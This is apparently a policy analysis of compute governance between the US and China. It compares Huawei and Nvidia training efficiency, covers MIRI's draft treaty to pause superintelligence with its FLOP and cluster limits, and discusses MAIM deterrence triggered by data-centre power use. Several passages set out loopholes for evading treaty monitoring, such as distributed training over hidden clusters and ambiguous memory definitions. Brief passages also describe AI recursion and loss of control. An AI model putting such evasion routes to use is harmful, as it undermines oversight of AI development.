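The comparison of Huawei's and Nvidia's machines assumed that developers in both countries achieve 40% of peak speed. Published figures for Huawei chips range from under 12% to over 52%, depending on the model and how much engineers have adapted the software. The higher figures are normal for language models, but they come from Huawei and from a Chinese institute that works with its machines. There is no good evidence that Zhipu or DeepSeek, two of China's leading developers, used Huawei chips to pre-train their main models of 2026. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens. Post-training then adapts the model to particular uses, usually with much less computation.

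### Huawei's own models

*Pangu Ultra* (2025), by Huawei's Pangu Team, describes a language model with 135 billion parameters that Huawei trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and by six gives a training compute of 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the European Union's threshold and about a tenth of the revoked American one. The team reports using about 29% of the compute that Llama 3.1 405B required, which gives nearly the same figure.

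The team worked hard to keep the chips busy. A model of this size does not fit on one chip, so Huawei divided its layers among eight groups of chips that pass results along like stations on an assembly line. The last group has to wait for work when a batch of data starts, and the first group runs out of work before the batch ends. If there are p groups and the batch comes in n portions, the chips are idle for this share of the time:

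**idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + n)**

Huawei trained 128 copies of the model in parallel on batches of 2,048 text sequences, so each copy processed 16 sequences per batch. With eight groups, the idle share was 7/23, or about 30%. Huawei then gave each group six smaller sets of layers from different parts of the model, so that later groups could start sooner. This had the same effect as multiplying the number of portions by six, and reduced the idle share to 7/103, or 6.8%. After Huawei balanced the work further, utilization reached about 43%. Huawei then raised it to over 52%, mainly by combining operations so that chips could exchange data while they computed.

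Pangu Ultra uses all of its parameters for every token. Most leading Chinese models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token to only a few specialized parts of the network. They need less arithmetic but are harder to run efficiently, because chips must keep sending tokens to one another and the most popular experts become overloaded. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes Huawei's model of this type, which has 718 billion parameters and uses 39 billion per token. Huawei trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips and raised utilization from 18.9% to 30.0%. The intermediate figures below are calculated from the relative gains the team reports.

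| Cumulative change | Utilization |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 18.9% |
| Free memory by recomputing some intermediate results and moving others off the chip | 21.9% |
| Exchange data during computation | 24.3% |
| Reduce delays caused by the ordinary processors that direct the chips | 28.2% |
| Combine small operations | 30.0% |

Utilization fell from 52% to 30%, a factor of 1.7, but the mixture of experts needs about 3.5 times less arithmetic per token, so the same chips would process about twice as many tokens per second. The drop therefore does not mean that Huawei used its chips worse the second time. The two models also have similar scores. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the mixture of experts scored 81.3% and the older model 80.8%. Because utilization depends on the model's design as well as the hardware, a fair comparison with Nvidia would require training the same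 model on both companies' chips.

Huawei could also choose a model that suited its chips, and its team simulated about 10,000 configurations to find one. Because the Ascend multiplies matrices in blocks of 16 by 16, the team recommends dimensions that are multiples of 256, which still divide evenly when many chips share the work. A developer moving an existing model from Nvidia's chips cannot choose its dimensions to suit the Ascend.

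### DeepSeek's model on Huawei's machine

In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 with Ascend 910C chips. With openly available training software, the institute achieved a utilization of only 11.67%. After its engineers reorganized the communication between chips and rewrote the slowest programs, utilization rose to 34.22%.

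Communication was a bigger problem than slow arithmetic, taking up 52% of the chips' working time in the institute's measurements. About a quarter of the rest went to the model's "sparse attention", which selects the relevant parts of a long text instead of comparing every token with every other. This selection requires irregular memory access, which leaves the arithmetic units mostly idle. During ordinary matrix multiplication, by contrast, the Ascend's matrix unit was busy more than 90% of the time.

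The institute's result is still weaker evidence than a full pre-training run would be, because the institute started from DeepSeek's finished model and trained it further on planning problems such as scheduling and transport. Tom's Hardware was sceptical of the claim from Shenzhen, saying it came without a running time, a comparison with Nvidia or any measure of efficiency. The institute's technical report does include a measure of efficiency.

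Developers who switch to Huawei also have to replace Nvidia's CUDA, the software platform on which most AI programs run, with Huawei's CANN. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) gives the example of vLLM, a popular program for serving language models to users. The version for Huawei's Ascend chips rewrites large parts of the original and offers only some of the features available on CUDA. Which features work also varies from version to version.

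### The hardware behind GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4

Zhipu released its model GLM-5 in February 2026. In the technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu and Tsinghua University report that they adapted the model to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Ascend. The chapter on these chips is about running the finished model, for instance by compressing it to fit on a single Ascend server. Zhipu and Tsinghua don't name any chips in the section on training infrastructure. During reinforcement learning, a part of post-training, Zhipu tried a CUDA program for selecting tokens, but it severely damaged the model's performance. Zhipu probably ran at least that experiment on Nvidia hardware, for which CUDA was designed, although some Chinese chips can also run CUDA code.

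Press accounts conflict on how Zhipu used domestic chips for GLM-5. Reuters, citing Zhipu's statement, reported that the company had used them "for inference", which means running a model rather than training it. An article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, also titled *GLM-5*, nevertheless cites Reuters for the claim that Zhipu trained the model entirely on Ascends. The company Digital Applied points out on its blog that Zhipu announced Ascend training for a smaller model, GLM-Image, in January 2026 but made no such announcement for GLM-5. Zhipu would have had good reason to advertise the larger achievement, so its silence suggests that it relied at least partly on other chips.

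DeepSeek could not complete a single successful training run of its planned R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, according to August 2025 press reports summarized by Tom's Hardware. The reported causes were unstable performance, slow connections between chips and gaps in CANN. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Ascends for inference. This account is second-hand, but the problems it describes are consistent with the communication delays the Shenzhen institute later measured.

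DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026. EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026), on the website of DeepSeek's home city, presents the model as a step away from American hardware. The article cites a narrower statement from DeepSeek that it had verified its method of distributing experts among chips on Nvidia hardware and on Huawei hardware. This does not establish which chips V4 was trained on, because a developer can test a method on both kinds and train the finished model on either. DeepSeek does not appear to have disclosed how it divided V4's training between them.

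Ascend support at launch was also mainly for inference. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that three generations of Ascend hardware could run DeepSeek's V4 on the day of its release, and that Huawei's larger machines came with sample code for fine-tuning, a form of post-training. SemiAnalysis found that V4-Pro also ran on Nvidia's CUDA platform from the first day. Tom's Hardware describes V4-Pro as the first DeepSeek model built around Ascend from the outset, but these reports don't establish that DeepSeek trained it on Huawei's chips.

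A shortage of Huawei chips would not by itself have stopped DeepSeek from training V4-Pro on them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which implies about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training. At 30% utilization, about 5,300 Ascend 910Cs, or 14 CloudMatrix machines, could do this in 90 days. That is about 1% of the 430,000 such chips that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek needs many more chips in total, because it also runs experiments, does post-training and serves users. But if it avoided Ascends for the main training run, unreliable hardware and immature software are more likely reasons than a lack of chips.

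### How utilization changes the effect of a limit

The table uses the specifications in the previous section and assumes that American developers achieve 40% utilization on Nvidia's GB200 racks, while Chinese developers achieve various levels on the CloudMatrix 384. The two middle columns show how much more training the United States can do in the same time under equal limits. The last column shows what China needs for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The United States needs about 12,900 chips and 26 MW for the same run.

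| Chinese utilization | US advantage, equal number of chips | US advantage, equal power | China's needs for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.2 times | 2.3 times | 41,000 chips, 60 MW |
| 30%, as for Pangu Ultra MoE | 4.3 times | 3.1 times | 55,000 chips, 80 MW |
| 11.67%, as for V4-Pro before optimization | 11 times | 7.9 times | 141,000 chips, 205 MW |

Lower utilization increases the American advantage whether the limit is on chips, power, FLOP/s or H100-equivalents. The bottom row shows the effect of badly adapted software and isn't a forecast, since the Shenzhen institute almost tripled its utilization on the same machines. The row also overstates China's disadvantage under a power limit if inspectors measure actual consumption, because idle chips draw less than their rated power.

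A limit on total FLOP still allows both countries a training run of 10^26 FLOP at any utilization. A Chinese developer short of chips could train for longer. With 41,000 chips at 30% utilization, the run would take 120 days instead of 90.

However, the limit has to specify which operations count. These papers report "model FLOPs utilization", which includes only the arithmetic the model requires. When Huawei's engineers delete intermediate results to save memory and compute them again later, the repeated operations do not raise the figure. An agreement that counted every operation the chips performed would count the repeated ones toward a developer's limit, while one that multiplied parameters by tokens would not. China would have reason to prefer the second method, since its developers have less memory to work with.

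### Could equal FLOP favour China?

An American negotiator could object that equal FLOP does not mean equal capability, because chip scarcity has forced Chinese developers to make better use of each operation. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, Barath Harithas predicted that China would seek breakthroughs in efficient algorithms that would make export controls on chips less relevant. If he is right, a treaty that gave both countries the same total FLOP could let China build the better model.

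The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a twelfth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Yet V3 beat Llama on every coding and mathematics test in the comparison of base models in Huawei's paper *Pangu Ultra*. The table adds newer models and lists FLOP for pre-training only. All figures except those for Llama and V3 are estimates based on parameter and token counts.

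| Model | Parameters used per token | Pre-training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | About 3 × 10^24 |
| Pangu Ultra (2025) | 135 billion | 1.07 × 10^25 |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 40 billion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

V4-Flash is the clearest sign that efficiency has continued to improve. DeepSeek pre-trained it with less computation than V3, but in the company's internal tests its base model surpassed V3.2's on most benchmarks, even though V3.2 is an improved successor to V3. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro outperformed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks and trailed the best American models by three to six months. V4-Pro's total pre-training computation is slightly below the European threshold,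 which the older Pangu Ultra exceeds.

This does not show that Chinese developers are more efficient than American ones. The leading American companies do not publish how much compute they used to train their newest models, so outsiders cannot compare the two countries at equal FLOP. Llama is a poor substitute because it uses all its parameters for every token, while V3 is a mixture of experts and uses only some of them. Huawei's two models differ in the same way, and the one that uses 39 billion parameters per token performs about as well as the one that uses 135 billion. Much of V3's advantage over Llama could therefore come from the mixture-of-experts design, which is available to everyone. Google researchers introduced important early versions of it.

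Some of the apparent efficiency also depends on American computing. For reinforcement learning, Zhipu chose problems that its previous model rarely solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve. GLM-5's total does not include the computation that OpenAI and Google used to build those models. A treaty that counted only a developer's own operations would miss this help, which would be most valuable to whichever country was behind.

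The usual reply to the American objection is that other developers can adopt published methods. Zhipu built GLM-5 with DeepSeek's sparse attention, which cuts the computation for attention by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long texts. Zhipu adapted its model to the method using only 20 billion tokens, compared with DeepSeek's 944 billion. Both companies also trained with Muon, a published algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters. American developers can read the same papers, and can download V4 to study on their own Nvidia chips.

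This reply is persuasive as long as Chinese developers keep publishing. They currently disclose more than their leading American competitors, so American developers can learn Chinese methods more easily than Chinese developers can learn American ones. An equal FLOP limit might then favour the Americans, who could combine Chinese methods with secret ones of their own. But a treaty would make efficient algorithms more valuable to both sides and could lead Chinese companies to stop publishing.

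Giving China a smaller FLOP allowance would be a poor remedy because negotiators cannot reliably measure the difference it would correct. They could instead lower the ceiling for both countries at regular intervals as algorithms improve. This would slow the rise in capability that the ceiling permits, though it would not remove an advantage that one side had kept secret.

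## A draft treaty that counts in H100-equivalents

A shortage of chips matters less under a lower ceiling on training, because even a country with few chips can reach it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one of the lowest ceilings so far. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that campaigns against building AI much smarter than humans before anyone knows how to control it. They wrote a complete treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of more capable general AI, potentially for decades, while people continued to use existing models. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to sign, and they call their figures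 best guesses.

| Quantity | Limit | Consequence of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | 10^22 FLOP | Prior approval and monitoring |
| Training run | 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Speed of a cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | Registration and monitoring |
| Memory of a cluster's chips | 1,280 GB | Registration and monitoring |

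Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training compute instead. They set the ban a little below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used for V3, which leaves some margin for better algorithms. Models trained with 10^22 FLOP have seemed harmless so far, so monitoring starts there.

The speed limit for clusters follows from these two figures. Sixteen H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization, need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The owner of a small unregistered cluster could therefore evade monitoring, but a forbidden run would be impractically slow. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect very few private individuals.

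The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP almost eliminates the effect of the hardware gap on permitted training. At 40% utilization, one of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 systems could complete the largest permitted run in 96 days, and two of Nvidia's GB200 racks could complete it in 80. DeepSeek used almost ten times as much computation to pre-train V4-Pro, so the ceiling would constrain developers in both countries.

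### How the draft counts operations

The draft treaty counts a training run's FLOP in two ways and uses the higher total. The first counts operations in whatever format the developer used, and the second converts them into equivalent 16-bit operations. The draft includes no conversion table, but if the conversion follows bit length, as total processing performance (TPP) does, a 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit operations and an 8-bit operation equals half of one. A run of 10^24 8-bit operations would then count as 10^24 FLOP, and a run of 10^24 32-bit operations as 2 × 10^24.

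Using less precise numbers therefore doesn't reduce the amount of compute counted against a developer's limit. This suits China, because the Ascend 910C lacks the fast 8-bit floating-point mode that Nvidia's chips have.

The draft defines FLOP by the number of operations performed, which seems to include those that chips repeat to save memory. Repeating a model's whole forward calculation, the part of training that produces its output, adds about a third to the total. A developer who did this could process only three quarters as many tokens under the ceiling. Huawei's engineers repeat some calculations to save memory, so China might ask for an exemption.

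For clusters, the draft defines an H100-equivalent either by the H100's 16-bit speed or by its TPP of 15,824, and counts only dense speeds. The two definitions agree only for chips whose speed doubles each time the bit length halves. Huawei plans to make the Ascend 960PR four times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit. Its TPP would be 16,000 at 8-bit and 32,000 at 4-bit, so it could count as one H100-equivalent or two. Up to 15 of the chips would stay under the speed limit using the 8-bit figure, but only seven using the 4-bit figure. The higher value would overstate what the chip contributes to training, for which developers mostly use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. An annex to the treaty would have to specify which number format to use.

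### The cluster limits on real chips

Scher and colleagues chose the H100-equivalent because they consider operations per second the most relevant property of an AI chip, and memory important but less so. An unmonitored cluster must stay within limits on both, so the limit that allows fewer chips applies. For Huawei chips, that is the memory limit. The table is calculated from the chips' specifications.

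| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips allowed by speed | Chips allowed by memory | Speed of the largest unmonitored cluster, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Nvidia GB200 class | 192 GB | 6 | 6 | 15.2 |
| Nvidia A100 | 80 GB | 50 | 16 | 5.0 |
| Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 20 | 10 | 7.9 |
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 28 | 8 | 4.4 |

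Under the two limits, an owner of GB200-class chips can have more than three times as much unmonitored computing as an owner of Ascend 950DTs, because the chips have different ratios of memory to speed. The limits together allow 81 GB for each petaFLOP/s, the same ratio as the H100. GB200-class chips have 77 GB per petaFLOP/s, so the memory limit doesn't reduce how much computing their owner can have. The 910C has 164 GB and the 950DT has 263 GB, so their owners reach the memory limit before the speed limit. HBM is scarce in China, but each Huawei chip has a lot of memory relative to its slow processor.

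The memory limit also affects the A100, an older American chip, so it does not single out China. The limits can also be restrictive for the newest American chips. One Nvidia Rubin counts as 8.8 H100-equivalents, and two exceed the speed limit, so an owner could keep only one outside the monitoring system, though that one chip is still twice as fast as eight Ascend 950DTs combined.

A cluster that reaches the limit must be registered but is not banned, so the harm to China is moderate. It would fall mainly on universities and small companies, which might have to move their chips to a monitored data center and use them remotely. At the CloudMatrix's price of $8.2 million, ten of its chips cost about $214,000, so a Chinese laboratory could reach the limit after spending less than half the price of sixteen H100s. The unmonitored clusters also differ in what they can train. At 50% utilization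 in 8-bit arithmetic, six GB200-class chips reach 10^22 FLOP in about eight days, while eight Ascend 950DTs take 28 days.

The draft is also unclear about what counts as memory. It refers to "accelerator memory", but *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes the limit as 1,280 GB of HBM. The difference matters for the Ascend 950PR, which makes up about half of Huawei's expected output for 2026, because Huawei markets the chip's slower memory as its own type of HBM. If inspectors didn't accept that memory as HBM, an owner could keep 32 of these chips unmonitored instead of 10.

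Scher and colleagues do not apply the memory limit consistently either. Their definition of a covered cluster includes it, but their article on registration describes a covered cluster only as one with more than 16 H100-equivalents of "capacity". An owner of fifteen Ascend 910Cs could argue that "capacity" means speed and that the cluster is exempt.

### Why the draft counts memory

The original draft limited only the speed of clusters. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that this did not sufficiently address evasion through distributed training, in which a developer spreads a run over many small clusters in different places. In the simplest version, each cluster trains a complete copy of the model on different data and occasionally exchanges the results with the others over the internet. Together, the clusters can complete a forbidden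 run without any of them exceeding the speed limit.

Each cluster needs enough memory for its copy of the model. A common rule of thumb for training is 16 bytes per parameter, which covers the parameter itself and the values used to adjust it. On that basis, 1,280 GB is enough for at most 80 billion parameters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* gives the example of 50 A100s, which are about as fast as 16 H100s but have 4,000 GB of memory and could hold 250 billion parameters. The memory limit, which was added to the draft later, closes this gap.

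The same reasoning applies to Huawei's chips. Under a speed limit alone, an owner could keep 28 Ascend 950DTs with 4,032 GB of memory, slightly more than the 50 A100s have. China therefore cannot dismiss the memory criterion as a pretext. The criterion also limits model size equally for everyone, since six GB200-class chips have 1,152 GB and could hold about 72 billion parameters.

The limit's effect on evasion is less equal. To complete a run of 10^24 FLOP within a year, using 16-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization and losing no time to communication, a developer would need five hidden clusters of GB200-class chips with or without the memory limit. With Ascend 950DTs, the developer would need five clusters without the limit and fifteen with it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* defends the limit because more clusters require more purchases, staff and sites, which give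 investigators more chances to notice. For models small enough to fit, the limit increases the number of clusters needed with Huawei's chips but not with Nvidia's GB200 class.

### Possible repairs

Negotiators could try to reduce the difference without reopening the loophole for distributed training. The table compares the present draft with a limit on speed alone and with three possible fixes. For each, it gives the speed, in H100-equivalents, of the largest unmonitored cluster and the most memory that any of the three clusters would have.

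| Rule | GB200 class | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT | Most memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present draft | 15.2 | 7.9 | 4.4 | 1,280 GB |
| Speed limit only | 15.2 | 15.8 | 15.5 | 4,032 GB |
| Double the memory limit | 15.2 | 15.8 | 9.4 | 2,560 GB |
| Halve the speed limit, keep the memory limit | 7.6 | 7.9 | 4.4 | 1,280 GB |
| Limit the average of the two scores | 15.2 | 10.3 | 7.2 | 1,872 GB |

Doubling the memory limit would help owners of the 910C most, but would also allow hidden clusters to train models twice as large. The treaty could instead limit the average of a cluster's speed and memory, each expressed as a percentage of its present limit, and cover any cluster whose average exceeded 100%. This would cut the GB200 class's advantage over the 950DT from more than three times to about twice, and would weaken security less than doubling the memory limit would.

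Halving the speed limit is the only one of these changes that reduces the gap without giving evaders more memory. Scher and colleagues already expect the limit might have to fall to eight H100-equivalents. But if negotiators also halved the memory limit to match eight H100s, owners of the 910C could keep only five chips, and the original gap would return. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think clusters become quite difficult to find below 100 H100-equivalents, and the limit they propose is already well below that.

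A clause covering only clusters that exceed both limits would exempt the 50 A100s again, because they stay under the speed limit. Negotiators could instead impose lighter duties, such as a declaration and a slow internet connection, on clusters that exceed only the memory limit. The draft already permits different inspection methods for different clusters and restrictions on their connection speed. However, Scher and colleagues warn that governments might see different inspection methods as unfair.

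### Who can change the figures

The coalition's Executive Council would initially have two members, the United States and China. It would decide by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the monitoring system. The head of that body could change the training thresholds or the cluster limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would expire after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

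China could therefore stop the United States from permanently tightening the limits, but it would need American consent to correct the memory criterion. Equal vetoes protect the existing text, so they favour whichever country benefits from it. The negotiations before signature would therefore matter more than the revision procedure. Other countries would have less influence, since they could recommend amendments but not vote on them, though the Council might admit more members later.

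Either government could also block individual training runs. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, in any member country, could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved it in writing. An American inspector could delay Chinese projects for commercial reasons, although China could retaliate in the same way.

The Council must also agree unanimously before inspectors can search a suspected site at short notice. As written, this seems to let the United States or China block a search of its own territory. The draft partly compensates by giving both governments all monitoring data and encouraging them to use their own intelligence services.

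### What each country would give up

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the loss of America's technological lead in AI as a drawback of their plan. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. But America's advantage in chips is much larger than a six-month lead suggests, and under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP the United States could no longer use that advantage to train better models. The plan therefore requires the United States to give up more than China in order to give both countries nearly equal capability in new training.

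The United States would still keep some of its lead. The treaty would not give members access to one another's existing models, and American companies could go on running theirs on most of the world's AI chips. Chinese developers publish many of their models, so Americans could use those too. The limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training would make it harder for China to close the remaining gap by improving its existing models.

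China would have its own reason to hesitate, because it would have to report smuggled chips to the United States, whose export controls the smugglers had broken. Members must register every covered cluster within 120 days, including the type, quantity and location of its chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

The draft also restricts research into better AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. More efficient chips use less electricity, which would make a secret data center easier to hide. The restriction applies to everyone, but Nvidia is far ahead of Huawei, so it would preserve the present gap between American and Chinese chips.

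China could reduce the difference by importing chips. The treaty's technical body would approve chip sales between members by default, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the agreement of both the United States and China. The stated reason for the stricter rule is that chips last a few years, whereas a country that withdrew from the treaty could keep producing them with imported equipment for much longer. China might therefore get Nvidia's products but would need American consent to build better factories. Even access to chips is not guaranteed, because the draft does not require the United States to repeal its own export controls.

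### Ceilings in other proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the draft with three other proposals that give figures. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system to prevent training above a critical threshold. Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would license large projects and ban the largest. Speeds are in FLOP/s, and a dash means the comparison lists no figure.

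| Proposal | Training run: licence or monitoring | Training run: ban | Cluster speed: licence or monitoring | Cluster speed: ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^16 | – |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | – | 10^25 FLOP | – | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 | 10^19 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 | 10^20 |

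Reaching the lowest of these ceilings in a 90-day run at 40% utilization takes about 325 H100-equivalents, which is trivial for both countries. Reaching the highest in the same time takes more than a third of Huawei's estimated production for 2026. The most restrictive proposal therefore brings the two countries closest to equal in the training they can do, but it also requires the United States to give up the most.

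*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* also ban clusters above a certain speed, but the draft treaty does not. At the limit in *Keep the Future Human*, 10^20 FLOP/s, the two countries would need the following hardware. The power figures exclude cooling for the buildings.

| Machines | Number format | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 and GB200 NVL72 | 16-bit | 128,000 chips, 186 MW | 40,000 chips, 81 MW |
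| Ascend 950DT and Vera Rubin | 8-bit | 109,000 chips, 170 MW | 5,700 chips, 18 MW |

With the newer machines, China needs 19 times as many chips as the United States to reach the limit, up from 3.2 times with the 2025 machines. Under Miotti's limit of 10^19 FLOP/s, the figures in the table would be a tenth as large, but the ratios would be the same.

The number format used to measure speed would determine whether the limit constrained China. DeepSeek's planned data center in Inner Mongolia would exceed the limit in 8-bit arithmetic, at about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, but comply in 16-bit, at 7 × 10^19. xAI's Colossus had already reached about 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic by the end of 2025, so the United States would have to split or shrink such a cluster under either format.

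### Figures that differ by country

None of the four proposals sets separate figures for the United States and China. *The Closing Window* (2026), which adopts the main elements of Scher and colleagues' system, also assumes one training threshold for all states. The draft treaty's unequal rules treat the two leading powers differently from all other states.

One reason is probably that these proposals treat dangerous AI as a threat to everybody, wherever it is built. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP is no safer because its developer used inefficient chips, so an extra allowance for China would also increase the danger. This argument supports equal limits on total FLOP, but it is much weaker for limits on chips or electric power, because a country with more efficient chips could do more training under the same limit.

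A fictional scenario in Scher's earlier work with Lisa Thiergart, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), comes closest to terms that differ by country. In it, the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and an American company develops a system that can do almost all remote work. China fears that the system will rapidly lead to superintelligence and threatens war. The two governments then sign a mostly one-sided agreement under which China checks that American development stays slow. Inspectors concentrate on the United States because China has little computing power to inspect. In return for accepting a slower American project, China might receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains. The scenario varies inspections and compensation by country but does not set a numerical limit for either country.

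## Electric power as a trigger for deterrence

Governments can make threats even when they cannot agree on a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival states will probably threaten to disable one another's most dangerous AI projects, and that they could turn these threats into a stable form of deterrence. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

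Their reasoning starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state could design new weapons faster than anyone else and might neutralize its rivals' nuclear forces. The rivals could not rely on its promises, so they would want to stop the project while they still could. Under MAIM, they threaten to stop it before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

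The threatened response escalates from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers, and finally to wider hostilities. Each step gives the other government a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend talks, inspections and building data centers in remote places, where an attack would endanger fewer civilians.

### What would set off a response

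Hendrycks and colleagues aim the threat at "destabilizing AI projects" and do not set a threshold in chips, FLOP or megawatts. Their main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop better AI without human researchers. The first state to achieve this might improve its systems too quickly for others to catch up, or it might lose control of them.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three of them concern the red line, the act that triggers a response. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line, its rival must be able to monitor the line, and the threat must make clear where the line is. MIRI thinks a recursion does not work as a red line. AI already speeds up AI research, and its share of the work can grow gradually, so no single day marks the crossing. A foreign government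 would have to follow this from outside and would have little time to respond if the final stage went fast.

MIRI also finds the proposal circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they could not tell when to carry it out. MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, for example at the fabrication of advanced chips or the concentration of computing in data centers, and accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

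Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals, for example, have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. Governments could begin with a vague warning and clarify it in talks.

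The comparison with cyberattacks is only partly convincing. Even a vague threat about power grids refers to an event everybody would notice, but outsiders may not notice when a laboratory's AI systems no longer need human help. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* similarly questions whether great powers would recognize the critical threshold before a rival reached superintelligence.

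None of these papers proposes a trigger measured in megawatts. But electric power is one of the few quantities a government can estimate without inspectors in the other country, if it accepts MIRI's advice to watch the concentration of computing.

### Why power is easier to observe than chips

Chips are hidden inside buildings, and the total FLOP of a training run exists only in the developer's records. But an outside observer can roughly estimate the power used inside a building from the cooling equipment visible from above, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat that has to leave the building. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a 10 MW data center can fit into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings.

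Their estimate that satellites reliably reveal sites above 10 MW comes from one open study, in which a program that classifies satellite images found every data center above that size and missed the few smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the estimate assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that observers cannot entirely rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be hard to conceal.

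Counting chips would measure computing more directly than tracking electric power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips and their supply chain instead of searching for secret data centers, partly because training can be distributed across sites. But this requires inspections or cooperation from the other country, which a government relying on threats may not get. Public records are a poor substitute. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centers accounts for only 15% of the total.

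Power use is also weak evidence of what a site does. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which probably omits many in China, and some American cryptocurrency mines draw up to 500 MW. A trigger at the detection limit would therefore cover hundreds of ordinary businesses. A recursion would be especially hard to identify from power use, because thousands of AI researchers would look from outside much like a service answering users' questions.

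### Ten megawatts of Chinese and American chips

Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion of 10 MW into 10,000 H100-equivalents applies only to H100s. The table gives the same conversion for other machines, calculated from the ratings already given for Huawei's and Nvidia's machines, including those Tom's Hardware reported for the CloudMatrix 384 and the GB200 NVL72. The first two rows use 16-bit speeds and the last two use 8-bit speeds, each compared with the H100's speed in the same format. Counting the power used to cool the building would lower every figure in the middle column.

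| Machines installed | H100-equivalents in 10 MW | Power needed for 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 5,400 | 18 MW |
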